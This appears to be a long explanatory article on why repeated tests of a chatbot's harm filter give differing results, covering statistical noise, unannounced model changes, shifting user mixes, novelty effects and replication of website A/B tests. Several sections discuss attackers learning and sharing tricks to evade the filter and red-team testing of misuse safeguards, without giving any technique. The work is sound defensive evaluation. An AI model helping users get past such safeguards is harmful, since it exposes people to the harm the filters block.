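Reruns are more useful when the same prompts are tested with the filter on and off. A prompt that often draws harmful replies with the filter off may well do so with it on, which means much of the difference between prompts cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analysed this kind of paired comparison across many tests and model pairs, and found that the noise within prompts was typically larger than the noise between them. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming questions, two models have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant if each question is answered once and the results aren't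 paired. Either pairing the results or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Suppose the difference the filter makes has a variance between prompts of only 0.008. The variance within prompts doubles to 0.10, because replies vary both with the filter on and with it off. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 points after one run in each condition and 1.3 points after ten. With 1,000 prompts run once in each condition, it would be 1.0 points. For the same number of replies, adding prompts still reduces the error more than repeating them, but the advantage is much smaller, and writing 900 more good prompts is expensive.

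The developer can roughly estimate B and W from a small pilot and use them to choose the number of runs. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows why no standard number suits every test. It measures how well r runs per prompt distinguish one prompt from another as B/(B + W/r), which approaches 1 as the average for each prompt becomes more reliable. With five runs, the result was 0.96 for 250 different questions but only 0.27 for five versions of the same question, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. The data concern the brands that AI systems recommend, and a company affiliated with the author sells a product based on the method. But the explanation, that reruns distinguish very different prompts easily, applies to other tests too.

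### Different answers from the same data

The first version of Żatuchin's paper recommended standard numbers of runs. Żatuchin withdrew those recommendations after discovering that the reliability figures behind them matched the output of a synthetic data generator. A step in the analysis code had overwritten the real study data with synthetic data, and it would have overwritten any additional data too.

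Defensible choices in the analysis can also change a result. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) audits the author's earlier evaluation of eight openly available models. Each model listed the rules and conditions in up to 22 prompts, two to five times per prompt, with caching turned off so that the server could not return a stored answer. The average overlap between a model's repeated lists ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, where 1 means identical, and in 72% of the model-and-prompt pairs the lists were not all the same.

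Sarkar re-examined seven claims and assumptions, and only the claim that GPT-oss 120B was the least consistent model held up well. Sarkar repeatedly redrew the set of prompts at random and ranked the models again, and GPT-oss 120B stayed last in 99% of these trials. The model originally ranked most consistent kept first place in only 68%, and it had completed just three prompts.

Sarkar had measured some prompts more than once and had to decide which measurements to use. Under one rule, the collection with the larger time budget took priority, and under another, the earliest did. Both rules are reasonable, but the share of model-and-prompt pairs with perfectly consistent results was 27.6% under the first and 20.5% under the second. The choice changed the results for four of the eight models.

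Sarkar's software also stopped waiting for an answer after 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure. Two companies' models were probably slow, but an earlier version of the study concluded that they were inaccessible. Sarkar withdrew that claim. The exact cause remains unknown because the original models are no longer available.

The task was unrelated to safety, and Sarkar does not claim to know how common such problems are elsewhere. But a similar time limit could easily distort a test of the chatbot filter. The filter slows every conversation a little, so more replies will exceed the limit when it is on. If the analyst counts missing replies as harmless, the filter will seem to prevent harm that it only delayed. Dropping those replies may mean that the conversations with and without the filter are no longer comparable.

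### Changes to the product

The formula for noise assumes that the product stays the same between runs. Users and attackers change over time, and the product can change independently of them. A chatbot usually has a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users do not see. It may also look up documents before answering, which is called retrieval. The filter gives each reply a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. An operator can change any of these in minutes. Raising the threshold lets more harmful replies through, while removing a document with dangerous instructions leaves the filter with less harm to prevent.

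The company that supplies the underlying model can also change it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early evidence of this, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without edits fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had confused behaviour with capability. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted code with those marks as a failure even if the code was correct. Another test asked whether numbers were prime but used only primes, so a model that switched from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "not prime" appeared to have become worse at mathematics.

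The objection was sound, but changes in behaviour still matter to someone testing a safeguard. If the chatbot's filter looks for dangerous code in a particular format, a change in how the model formats code could stop the filter from working, even if the model's capabilities are the same.

The 2023 comparison used two dated versions of each model, so it does not show that a model changed silently under the same version name, which is harder to establish. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran 25 coding prompts three to five times each on several Claude models through the public website. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next day, which they took as a sign of a silent change. But some of their identical prompts also passed on one run and failed on another, so chance could explain the difference.

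### Faults that took weeks to find

The clearest evidence of unannounced changes comes from developers' accounts of their own mistakes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025. One fault, which began on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The fault tended to affect the same people repeatedly, because once a request reached the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too.

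Another fault came from a bug in the software that prepares the model to run on one type of chip. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug behaved differently when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

Anthropic reported that replies got worse in general and gave no figures for harmful ones, but a fault like this could easily affect a test of the chatbot filter. Suppose the developer turns the filter on just before a fault sends 16% of conversations to servers where harmful replies are twice as common. The filter still cuts harmful replies by 30%, but a before-and-after comparison would show them falling from 1,000 to 812 per million conversations, a cut of only 19%. With a randomised holdback group, the fault would affect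 users with and without the filter alike. The rates would be 812 with the filter and 1,160 without it, so the estimate would still be 30%.

Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming assistant. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. The company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons, introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added an instruction to keep replies short. These changes began and ended on different dates.

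| Dates in 2026 | Changes in effect |
|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Less reasoning by default |
| 26 March–6 April | Less reasoning by default, and the bug |
| 7–9 April | The bug |
| 10–15 April | None of the three |
| 16–19 April | The instruction to keep replies short |
| From 20 April | None of the three |

Someone who tested Claude Code in mid-March and again in mid-April could have compared two noticeably different products with the same model name. The changes did not affect the API, which software developers use to reach the model directly, so anyone testing through the API would have missed them. To learn how a product behaves, an evaluator needs to test the version its users have.

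Careful testing before release did not prevent these faults. Anthropic ran internal tests of the instruction to keep replies short for several weeks and found no problem. After users complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. Two unrelated internal experiments had also made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce. These accounts come from Anthropic and cover only the faults it found and chose to publish, so they cannot show how common such faults are.

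### New releases

Operators often move their products to a newer version of the same model and may assume that old safety results still apply. Fan, Li and colleagues tested that assumption in *The Moving Target*, a July 2026 audit of three generations from each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They gave each model five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety in three prompt formats, for a total of 180 evaluations. Every model answered the same 200 questions in each test.

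Scores changed by an average of 8.00 percentage points, up or down, from one model generation to the next. Fan and colleagues estimated that noise alone would have produced an average change of 2.22 points. Declines made up 47.5% of the changes. Qwen's truthfulness score rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

Some of these changes may reflect how the models answered rather than their ability, as with GPT-4's code in 2023. The models were also small, and four of the five tests were modified versions of the standard ones. The noise estimate is rough because it treats results as independent, although every generation answered the same questions.

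The audit compares announced releases, so it doesn't measure how often hosted models change without announcement. It also doesn't support a universal retesting interval, because the gap between generations ranged from under a month to about nine months, and Fan and colleagues explicitly draw no conclusion about a fixed schedule. Their results support retesting after each materially new release. For the chatbot filter, that means repeating the comparison with the filter on and off, because a mitigation's effect may shrink or reverse on a newer model.

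Sometimes the provider withdraws the old version before anyone can repeat the test. When Sarkar checked the eight ranked models again in August 2026, about ten weeks after the measurements, the provider had withdrawn four of them. Judges can also be withdrawn. Ayyagari had to abandon a comparison with an older Gemini judge because Google's cloud platform retired that judge during the study. An evaluator who has saved the original replies can at least have a new judge grade both the old and new replies, so that a change of judge is not mistaken for a change in the product.

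Retesting at each release would not be enough for a model that keeps learning from its users. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers an imaginary coding assistant that updates itself after every conversation. People who push back when it refuses a request often turn out to have legitimate reasons, so it gradually learns to refuse less. Six months later, the original safety test no longer describes the model in use. According to the article, this kind of learning has not reached leading models at scale. Remembering a user's name or looking up a document does not change a chatbot's underlying model, although it can still change the chatbot's replies.

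### When the comparison group changes

Running two versions at the same time protects a test from changes that affect both equally, but it protects less against changes to what the mitigation is compared with. A well-known dispute about Facebook is an example.

In autumn 2020, around the US presidential election, researchers working with Meta randomly gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. The comparison group kept the usual feed, which an algorithm ranks. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that people with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change significantly over the three months. Readers could easily conclude that Facebook's ranking algorithm normally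 protects people from misinformation.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues challenged that reading in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). During the original study, Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues found that these changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which the comparison group saw. The chronological feed therefore looked worse than it would have against Facebook's ordinary algorithm.

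The random assignment was still valid, and the experiment could give a fair estimate of the difference between the two feeds during those months. It would be a mistake to apply that estimate to a period without the emergency measures.

The same thing could make the chatbot filter look like a failure. Suppose there would be 1,000 harmful replies per million conversations without any safeguards, and the filter alone would stop 300 of them. During the test, the developer responds to a news story by adding an emergency instruction to the system prompt for both groups. The instruction prevents 500 harmful replies per million, including 250 of the 300 that the filter would have stopped. The group without the filter now has 500 harmful replies per million and the group with it has 450, so the measured reduction is 10%. With enough conversations, the test would correctly rule out a 30% reduction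 while the instruction was in place. If the developer withdrew the filter because of that result and later removed the instruction, harmful replies would return to 1,000 per million instead of the 700 expected with the filter.

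## How do changes in users and attackers alter the result?

The emergency instruction made the filter look weaker by preventing harm that the filter would otherwise have stopped. A change in who uses the chatbot can also make the filter look weaker, even if neither the filter nor any individual user's behavior has changed.

### A different mix of users

Suppose the chatbot's harmful replies go to two kinds of people. Ordinary users mostly run into them by accident, and the filter halves that harm. Practised evaders know how to word requests to get past the filter, so it doesn't reduce the harm from their use. Without the filter, ordinary users would account for 80% of the harm in March and 40% in June.

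| Month and users | Harmful replies per million conversations, filter off | Filter on | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, ordinary users | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| March, evaders | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| March, everyone | 1,000 | 600 | 40% |
| June, ordinary users | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| June, evaders | 600 | 600 | 0% |
| June, everyone | 1,000 | 800 | 20% |

The filter clears the developer's 30% threshold in March and misses it in June. A large enough run in June would correctly exclude a 30% cut, although nothing about the filter has changed. The overall reduction, R, is a weighted average:

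R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

Here r is the reduction within each group of users, and w is that group's share of the harm that would occur without the filter. Because w depends on harm rather than the number of users, a few very active evaders can halve the overall reduction without noticeably changing the user count.

In practice, the filter's effect within a group may also change. If it had also fallen from 50% to 40% among ordinary users, the June reduction would have been 16%, 24 points lower than in March. Multiplying each group's change in share by its average reduction over the two months gives the part of the decline due to the mix, 0.4 × 45% = 18 points. Multiplying each group's change in reduction by its average share gives the part due to the weaker effect on ordinary users, 0.6 × 10% = 6 points.

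The developer also needs the absolute numbers, because harm can reach a 40:60 split between ordinary users and evaders in two ways. In the table, harm from ordinary users has halved, so the filter prevents only 200 harmful replies per million conversations instead of 400. If harm from ordinary users had instead stayed at 800 replies per million and harm from evaders had risen from 200 to 1,200, the split would be the same and the filter would still cut total harm by 20%. But it would prevent 400 harmful replies per million, so withdrawing it would do as much damage as in March.

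Analysing the groups separately can also take less data. In June, a run needs about 353,000 conversations with the filter and as many without it for an 80% chance of detecting the overall 20% cut in harm. With ordinary users alone, it needs only about 118,000 of each to detect that the filter halves harm in that group, because it leaves out the evaders, who add noise and are unaffected by the filter.

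To do this, the developer has to sort users by something the filter cannot influence, such as their behaviour before the run. In *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, Chen, Liu and Xu (2018) describe a LinkedIn test of job recommendations on members whom an algorithm had classified as not actively looking for work. The better recommendations led some members to view more job pages, so the algorithm reclassified them and they dropped out of the experiment. A chatbot developer who defines evaders as people who reword blocked requests would have a similar problem, since only people with the filter have blocked requests to reword.

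LinkedIn checks for this kind of bias by comparing the number of users in each group with the number that random assignment should produce. If an even split yields 100,000 users without the filter and 98,500 with it, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments. The developer should find out why users are missing before interpreting any difference in harm.

### Responses that fade or grow

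The same users may also respond differently as they get used to a mitigation. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a novelty effect, which fades as the change stops being new, from a primacy effect, which grows as people adopt it. People might read a new safety warning carefully for a few days and then click past it. They might also keep retrying blocked requests for several weeks, until they learn that the requests will stay blocked.

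An early negative result is misleading when the mitigation's benefit grows over time. With a novelty effect, the benefit shrinks after the first week, so an early positive result is misleading.

It can be hard to tell which is happening. In an experiment on the msn.com home page, Microsoft replaced a button for its Outlook.com webmail with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but Sadeghi and colleagues believe many of these came from confused people trying to reach Outlook.com. The extra clicks on the button fell quickly from day to day, and Microsoft stopped the experiment early.

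The estimate for all clicks on the page was much less clear. On the first day it was statistically significant at 0.244, with an interval from 0.129 to 0.360. It then declined and was not significant for several days, so an analyst who looked only then would have found no significant effect. On the last day it was significant again. The first day's interval also overlapped with almost all the others, so it was hard to tell from the graph whether the effect had faded at all.

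Sorting the results by how many days each person had used the new page made the fading easier to see. But people with five days of use are probably the most loyal visitors, and they may have responded differently from the start.

Sadeghi and colleagues therefore propose a difference-in-differences test, which measures how much the gap between the two groups changes over time. Suppose a warning is being tested. In week one, there are 950 harmful outcomes per million conversations with the warning and 1,000 without it. In week four, there are 630 with it and 900 without it. The gap has grown from 50 to 270, so the warning seems to prevent 220 more harmful outcomes per million conversations in week four than in week one. The drop from 1,000 to 900 in the comparison group does not distort this estimate, because whatever caused it presumably affected both groups.

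The test cannot show that learning caused the growth in the warning's effect. The warning might work better on people who use the chatbot in week four. Google researchers introduced a more elaborate design, in which a third group starts getting the warning in week four. If that group has 855 harmful outcomes per million in the same week, the warning prevents 45 per million among people who have just started seeing it and 270 among people who have had it for a month. The difference of 225 is the effect of longer exposure. This design needs more users and planning, and Sadeghi and colleagues report that their simpler test has more statistical power.

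Google has also measured user learning after an experiment ends, by giving both groups the same version and checking whether they still behave differently. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) notes that this method gives no answer until the treatment period ends, which can take months. Its solution is to run a second experiment that reassigns people at random every day. Most people in that experiment have had little exposure to the change, so researchers can compare them with the long-exposed group while the main experiment is still running.

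When a mitigation fails, the team will often say that users need more time. This is sometimes right, but the team should have a specific reason to expect the effect to grow, preferably written down before seeing the result. *A/B Testing at Scale* (Dmitriev, 2016) describes the appeal for more time as a common response at Microsoft to disappointing experiments, but long experiments at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, showed little or no change over time. Google's experiments on the number and quality of adverts did find substantial learning by users.

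### Trends that are not there

Early results can also show a trend when users' behavior isn't changing. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, show a running estimate of a feature's effect at Microsoft that started well below zero and rose for four days. A straight line through the points suggested that the effect would soon turn positive. Kohavi and colleagues warn against taking such a pattern as a sign that users are starting to like the feature, because it is often to be expected without any change in how they respond.

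A running estimate averages all the days so far, so an unlucky start distorts it for some time. If a useless filter happens to show 40% more harm on its first day and no difference on the next three, the running estimates are 40%, 20%, 13% and 10%. This looks like steady improvement, even though the filter did nothing. Plotting each day separately avoids this, although the daily estimates are noisier.

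LinkedIn found another way for an effect to appear to fade. Its experiments often include people only once they have encountered a change, but then count everything they do, even on days when they do not encounter it. Suppose a chatbot warning that appears only on medical questions is analysed this way. On the first day, everyone in the analysis has had a chance to see the warning. A week later, perhaps only a third of them ask a medical question on a given day. If the warning still cuts harm by 30% on the days people see it and does nothing on other days, the measured cut falls from 30% to about 10%.

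Chen and colleagues call this a trigger-day effect, and LinkedIn's platform automatically checks every experiment for both trigger-day and novelty effects. To limit computation, it reuses existing summaries where possible. By default, these include results for the whole experiment so far and for the latest day alone. If an effect is fading, the latest day's result should be weaker than the overall result, but the platform also has to rule out noise and distinguish a novelty effect from a trigger-day effect.

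### Weekdays and weekends

Many products have different users, or users with different needs, at the weekend. If the chatbot filter cuts harm by 40% on weekdays and 5% at weekends, and the amount of harm without it would be the same every day, it cuts harm by 30% over a full week. A run from Friday to Sunday would accurately measure a 17% cut for those three days, and a run from Monday to Wednesday would accurately measure a 40% cut.

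The usual solution is to test in whole weeks. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (Mahmoudzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes two weeks as a typical length at Microsoft, but shows that the weekend can distort a two-week test if analysts use only each person's first seven days. This excludes people who join late, and those who remain may have an unrepresentative share of weekend use. The distortion was small in the paper's model, at most about 6% of the difference between weekend and weekday effects.

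Results can differ even between whole weeks. Microsoft's *External Validity of Online Experiments* (2024) examined more than a thousand experiments. For statistically significant results, the estimate after 14 days fell outside the 95% interval from the first 7 days 9% of the time. If the effect were constant, this would happen to a simple average only about 0.6% of the time, because the 14-day estimate includes the first week's data. In some of these cases the effect followed a steady trend, as a novelty or primacy effect would, but in others it moved up and down from day to day.

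### Why a longer experiment is not a full cure

A longer experiment gives slow effects time to appear, but it also allows more problems to distort the result. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) lists unstable cookies, survivorship bias, selection bias and perceived trends as reasons why a long-term result may not reflect the change under test.

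A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a browser to recognise it later. When people delete cookies or switch devices, an experiment that identifies users by cookie treats them as new users and may assign them to the other group. Facebook (2016) found that slightly over half of its users had more than one cookie in July 2015. Microsoft advises experimenters to use cookies only for short experiments.

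This mixing has little effect on the result for a filter that acts separately on each reply, but it matters much more for a warning that changes people's habits. Suppose people who have seen a warning go on to have 30% fewer harmful conversations, and 40% of the comparison group have seen it on another device. The comparison group's rate falls from 1,000 to 880 per million conversations, while the rate in the group with the warning is 700. The measured reduction is about 20%, so a warning that just meets the developer's 30% threshold appears to have failed.

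Requiring people to sign in helps, but evaders can open new accounts. Suppose 10% of accounts are in the holdback group, which has no filter, and the filter cuts harmful replies from 1,000 to 700 per million conversations, or by 30%. For every million holdback conversations, there are nine million with the filter, which stops 2,700 harmful replies. If evaders successfully retry a fifth of the stopped requests from new accounts in the holdback group, they add 540 harmful replies there and raise its rate to about 1,540 per million. Comparing the two groups would then suggest that the filter cuts harmful replies by 55%.

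Users who leave during a test can also distort its result. Dmitriev says that those who remain at the end of a long experiment are very different from the average user. Suppose casual users have 900,000 conversations with 200 harmful replies, while heavy users have 100,000 conversations with 800. A clumsy warning doesn't change any replies, but it annoys casual users so much that a third of their conversations disappear. The harm rate rises from 1,000 to 1,333 per million conversations, so the warning appears to have increased harm, although the total number of harmful replies has fallen from 1,000 to 933. Counting harm per person originally assigned to each group, including those who left, avoids this error.

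The groups can also influence each other. Dmitriev cites a Facebook experiment that hid positive posts from some users. Those users then posted fewer positive messages, which affected their friends in both groups. Chatbot users who share a way round the filter could also affect both groups, and a longer test gives them more time to share it.

Running a test for longer may not make its result more precise. At Microsoft, adding a second week of data increased the standard error 17% of the time. Microsoft takes this as a sign that the second week's data came from a substantially different population.

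### What a two-week study of chatbot warnings found

Some of these difficulties appear in a field study of chatbot warnings. *SAFETY NUDGES* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check each chatbot reply for problems such as overconfidence, invented facts and flattery. The 45 participants used chatbots for at least an hour a day. The extension recorded its warnings without showing them in the first week, then displayed them in the second.

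Almost everyone (44 of 45) agreed the tool had made them more aware of potential harms, but their behaviour changed less clearly. Participants asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot in 8.7% of their next messages after a hidden warning and 10.8% after a visible one. The difference was not statistically significant when participants' individual rates were compared (p = 0.321).

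This result is inconclusive. Even if every message were independent, the 95% interval for the change would run from a decrease of about 0.4 percentage points to an increase of 4.7 points, which is more than half of the original rate. The true interval should be wider because the messages came from only 40 people.

Participants reported checking important information elsewhere less often in the second week, though the change was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some described the tool as a safety net, so they may have relied on it to do the checking for them. Two to three weeks after the study, however, 26 of the 45 said that when using chatbots without the tool, they verified replies more than they had before the study.

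The study had no comparison group without visible warnings in the second week, so anything else that differed between the two weeks could have caused the change. Elangovan and colleagues make the same point about their survey comparisons. One week of visible warnings is also too short to show whether people would start to ignore them. Participants could earn up to $40 for rating the warnings, which gave them an unusual reason to pay attention. Only 45 of the 134 eligible people completed the study. The later survey relied on people's memories of their own behaviour. The study measured whether people questioned the chatbot, and that questioning may or may not reduce harm. The study gives a developer reasons to expect awareness and behaviour to diverge, but almost no basis for predicting a warning's effect after two months.

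### Attackers who learn

Attackers try to defeat a filter and share what works, while ordinary users adapt to it more or less by accident. A safeguard can therefore pass every early test and fail later.

For example, suppose the filter stops every attack except those by people who know a particular trick. In the first week 1% of attackers know it, and that share doubles each week.

| Week | Attackers who know the trick | Attacks stopped |
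|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 2 | 2% | 98% |
| 3 | 4% | 96% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 7 | 64% | 36% |

Runs in each of the first three weeks would agree closely but provide very little evidence about the filter's performance in week seven, even though the developer might reasonably think three successful replications were enough. A fixed set of old attack prompts would be an even worse test, because the filter could keep passing it indefinitely.

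A small trial can also underestimate how quickly attackers will adapt. If only 5% of accounts have the filter, most attackers never encounter it, and those who do can open another account. They have a much stronger reason to look for a way around the filter once it covers everyone.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this problem in a plan for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In the plan, a red team tries to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how many each member succeeds with in a given time. The developer then uses a model to estimate, from the effort required, how many people would persist long enough to cause harm.

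The developer repeats the red-team testing after release because the pool of attackers grows and the safeguards may become less effective. The red team keeps looking for new methods on social media and black markets, as real attackers would, and the developer has to respond before the estimated risk crosses the limit. Measuring the effort an attack takes, rather than counting successful attacks, can warn the developer before anyone has caused harm. For example, a skilled tester might need 40 hours to get past the safeguards in March and only 5 in June.

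The argument depends on the red team being at least as capable as the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attackers are novices with limited money, so their argument would not cover a well-funded group of experts. The argument is also a worked example with no field data, and it does not show how fast real attackers adapt.

The hypothetical developer also adapts, paying for reports of new attacks and updating the safeguards every 24 hours to block them. A red team that tests the filter just after someone publishes a new attack could find a failure that is fixed by the next day.

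## How often do experiments on live systems agree when run again?

Two runs of the same experiment can easily disagree, even if both are done honestly, when users, attackers and models all change. Much of the public evidence on how often this happens comes from commercial websites, which can show millions of visitors one of two versions of a page at random. These experiments tested buttons and checkout pages, not safeguards, and the researchers who repeated them were mostly checking claims of success.

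### Large repeats of small tests

The claim that rounded buttons raise the click rate by 55% came from 53 clicks in 474 visits with rounded buttons and 32 in 445 visits with square ones. The 95% interval for the rise ran from 3% to 147%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison for six weeks on the website of the theme park SeaWorld Orlando, and for 16 weeks on two Norwegian shopping sites, Obs and Obs-BYGG. SeaWorld changed every button on its site, while the shops changed only the add-to-basket button.

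| Experiment | Size | Click rate, square buttons | Click rate, rounded buttons | Relative rise | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 919 visits | 7.19% | 11.18% | 55% | 0.037 |
| SeaWorld | 2.9 million users | 47.13% | 47.21% | 0.16% | 0.20 |
| Obs-BYGG | 2.3 million users | 5.43% | 5.45% | 0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs | 2.0 million users | 10.07% | 10.14% | 0.73% | 0.09 |

The three large experiments contradict the small one but are consistent with each other. Their largest estimate is more than four times their smallest, but chance alone would produce a gap that wide at least one time in five. Evidoo, a company that keeps a database of website experiments, ran two more tests with about 167,000 users each and found that purchases rose by 0.68% and 0.07%. Those tests were weaker, with only a 33% chance of detecting a 2% rise.

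Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, report eight experiments on four popular ideas: rounded buttons, page speed, coupon code fields, and a button that stays on screen as the visitor scrolls. The median experiment had 2.4 million users. Each experiment had 80% power to detect an effect size chosen in advance, which ranged from 0.3% to 2.2%. All eight estimates were much smaller than the effects claimed earlier. Two were significant in the expected direction, one in the opposite direction, and five were not significant.

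If every idea had produced the effect its experiment was designed to detect, six or seven of the eight results should have been significant in the expected direction, and the chance of two or fewer would have been about 1 in 800. If none of the ideas had any effect, the chance of three or more significant results would have been below 1%. Some of the ideas probably have real effects, mostly smaller than the experiments could reliably detect. The project picked ideas with large reported gains, so two out of eight is a poor estimate of how often website experiments in general replicate.

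Even these experiments were too small to measure purchases or revenue properly, so Kohavi and colleagues used substitutes such as clicks. A chatbot developer makes the same kind of substitution when they count flagged replies because injuries to users are too rare to count.

### The winner's curse

Kohavi and colleagues believe that many of the earlier claims suffered from the winner's curse. When a test has low power, an estimate usually has to be larger than the true effect to be significant, so the "winners" of small tests look much better than they are.

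The original button test had 919 visits, so only a rise in clicks of roughly 50% would have been statistically significant. If rounded corners really raise clicks by 2%, the test had a 3% chance of finding a significant rise. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that such a finding would exaggerate the effect by a factor of about 28 on average. The 2% rise would then appear as about 56%, almost exactly the published figure.

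The chatbot filter has the same problem. In a run of 10,000 conversations per group, the 13-to-4 split needed for significance is an apparent 69% cut in harm. A filter that truly cuts harm by 30% can reach that split only by luck, and its measured effect would then be more than twice its true effect.

This kind of false success can lead a developer to conclude wrongly, after a later test, that the filter has stopped working. A developer who believes the 69% figure will calculate that a follow-up needs only about 22,000 conversations per group. A follow-up of that size would miss a 30% cut about four times in five.

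Non-significant results, by contrast, underestimate a real effect on average. The table shows the approximate average reduction that would be measured in significant and non-significant runs when a filter truly cuts harm by 30%.

| Power of each run | Average cut in significant runs | Average cut in non-significant runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 20% |
| 50% | 42% | 18% |
| 80% | 34% | 15% |

A non-significant run with 80% power understates the effect by half, although such runs are uncommon if the filter works. At every level of power, the average across all runs is still 30%, so a developer who keeps every result can estimate the effect correctly. A developer who keeps only the significant results will overrate the filter, and one who keeps only the non-significant results will underrate it.

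### How many website changes do nothing?

Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform. The experiments ran in 2014 on Optimizely's software, according to MarketerHire, which publishes a marketing newsletter. Berman and Van den Bulte estimate that about 70% of the changes had no effect, and that between 18% and 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false.

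*p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018), an earlier working paper by some of the same researchers, estimated that about 75% of experiments had no effect. It also found that about 73% of experimenters stopped a test just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence, which produces extra false successes.

The 70% figure in *False Discovery in A/B Testing* also gives a rough estimate of false failures. Of 1,000 changes, 700 would have no effect, and about 35 of those would be significant by chance. If one significant result in five is false, there would be another 140 that are real. The experiments would therefore detect 140 of the 300 real effects (47%) and miss 160.

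| Per 1,000 changes, 300 with real effects | 47% power | 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Real effects detected | 140 | 240 |
| Real effects missed | 160 | 60 |
| Share of significant results that are false | 20% | 13% |
| Share of non-significant results that hide a real effect | 19% | 8% |

Larger experiments would reduce both kinds of mistake, but false failures more than false successes. Berman and Van den Bulte attribute the false successes mostly to the large number of changes that do nothing, and a larger sample would not reduce that number. The count of false failures goes beyond what they report and includes every missed effect other than zero, including many that would be too small to matter.

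### When the mistake is a false failure

Published repeat experiments offer little direct evidence about false failures, where a developer wrongly judges that a mitigation has failed. Researchers usually retest claims that something works. A team that drops a change after a bad result has little reason to test it again, so false failures could be common without producing many public examples.

Kohavi and colleagues describe one negative result that turned out to be unreliable. The Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, tested rounded corners on its donation box and got an estimated effect of −15%. Its staff thought this was implausibly large and asked an outside statistician, who noticed that the two groups were unbalanced. A bug had made the rounded version's share of the data vary between 50% and 100%, when it should have stayed at 50%. Finding the bug did not show that rounded corners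 help, so the foundation knew no more about their effect than it had before the test. Faults in assignment may not be rare, since Matias (2024) found possible problems in 22% of the A/B tests in one research archive.

The clot-dissolving drugs described earlier are a better example of an overturned verdict. Most of the separate trials had been too small, so nobody had to find a fault in them to overturn it.

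To help separate these cases, Kohavi and colleagues use a method from Uri Simonsohn, who compares a small study to a small telescope. If a larger telescope shows nothing where a small one seemed to show a planet, the planet might still exist, but the original sighting was not good evidence for it. The analyst works out how large an effect would have given the original study 33% power, then checks whether the new estimate is significantly smaller. For the button test, that effect is a rise of well over 30%, and the new experiments rule out even a 2% rise.

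The comparison also applies to failures. Suppose a March run of the chatbot filter with 10,000 conversations per group finds nothing, and a much larger run in April finds a 30% cut. The March run had only an 11% chance of detecting a cut that size, so the two results barely conflict, and the developer doesn't need to assume that anything changed between the runs.

Surprising results are also worth checking, whether they show a large effect or none. Before any results from the Norwegian shops were available, Kohavi and colleagues asked practitioners to predict the effect of rounded buttons. Among the 87 who had worked on more than ten A/B tests, the median prediction was 0.1% and the highest was 8.2%. They were volunteers whose past accuracy had not been checked, but a result of 55% was far above all their predictions. A chatbot developer could collect similar predictions before testing a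 filter. If the filter blocked most harmful replies on a realistic set of prompts but appears to do nothing in live use, the developer should check the test before concluding that the filter failed.

The failure rate of website ideas is much less useful, because a filter that has already done well on test prompts may be more likely to work than a typical website idea. Website owners also look for gains of a percent or less in common events such as clicks, while a mitigation has to make a large difference to a rare event. Attackers also adapt to a filter in a way that website visitors don't adapt to a new button.

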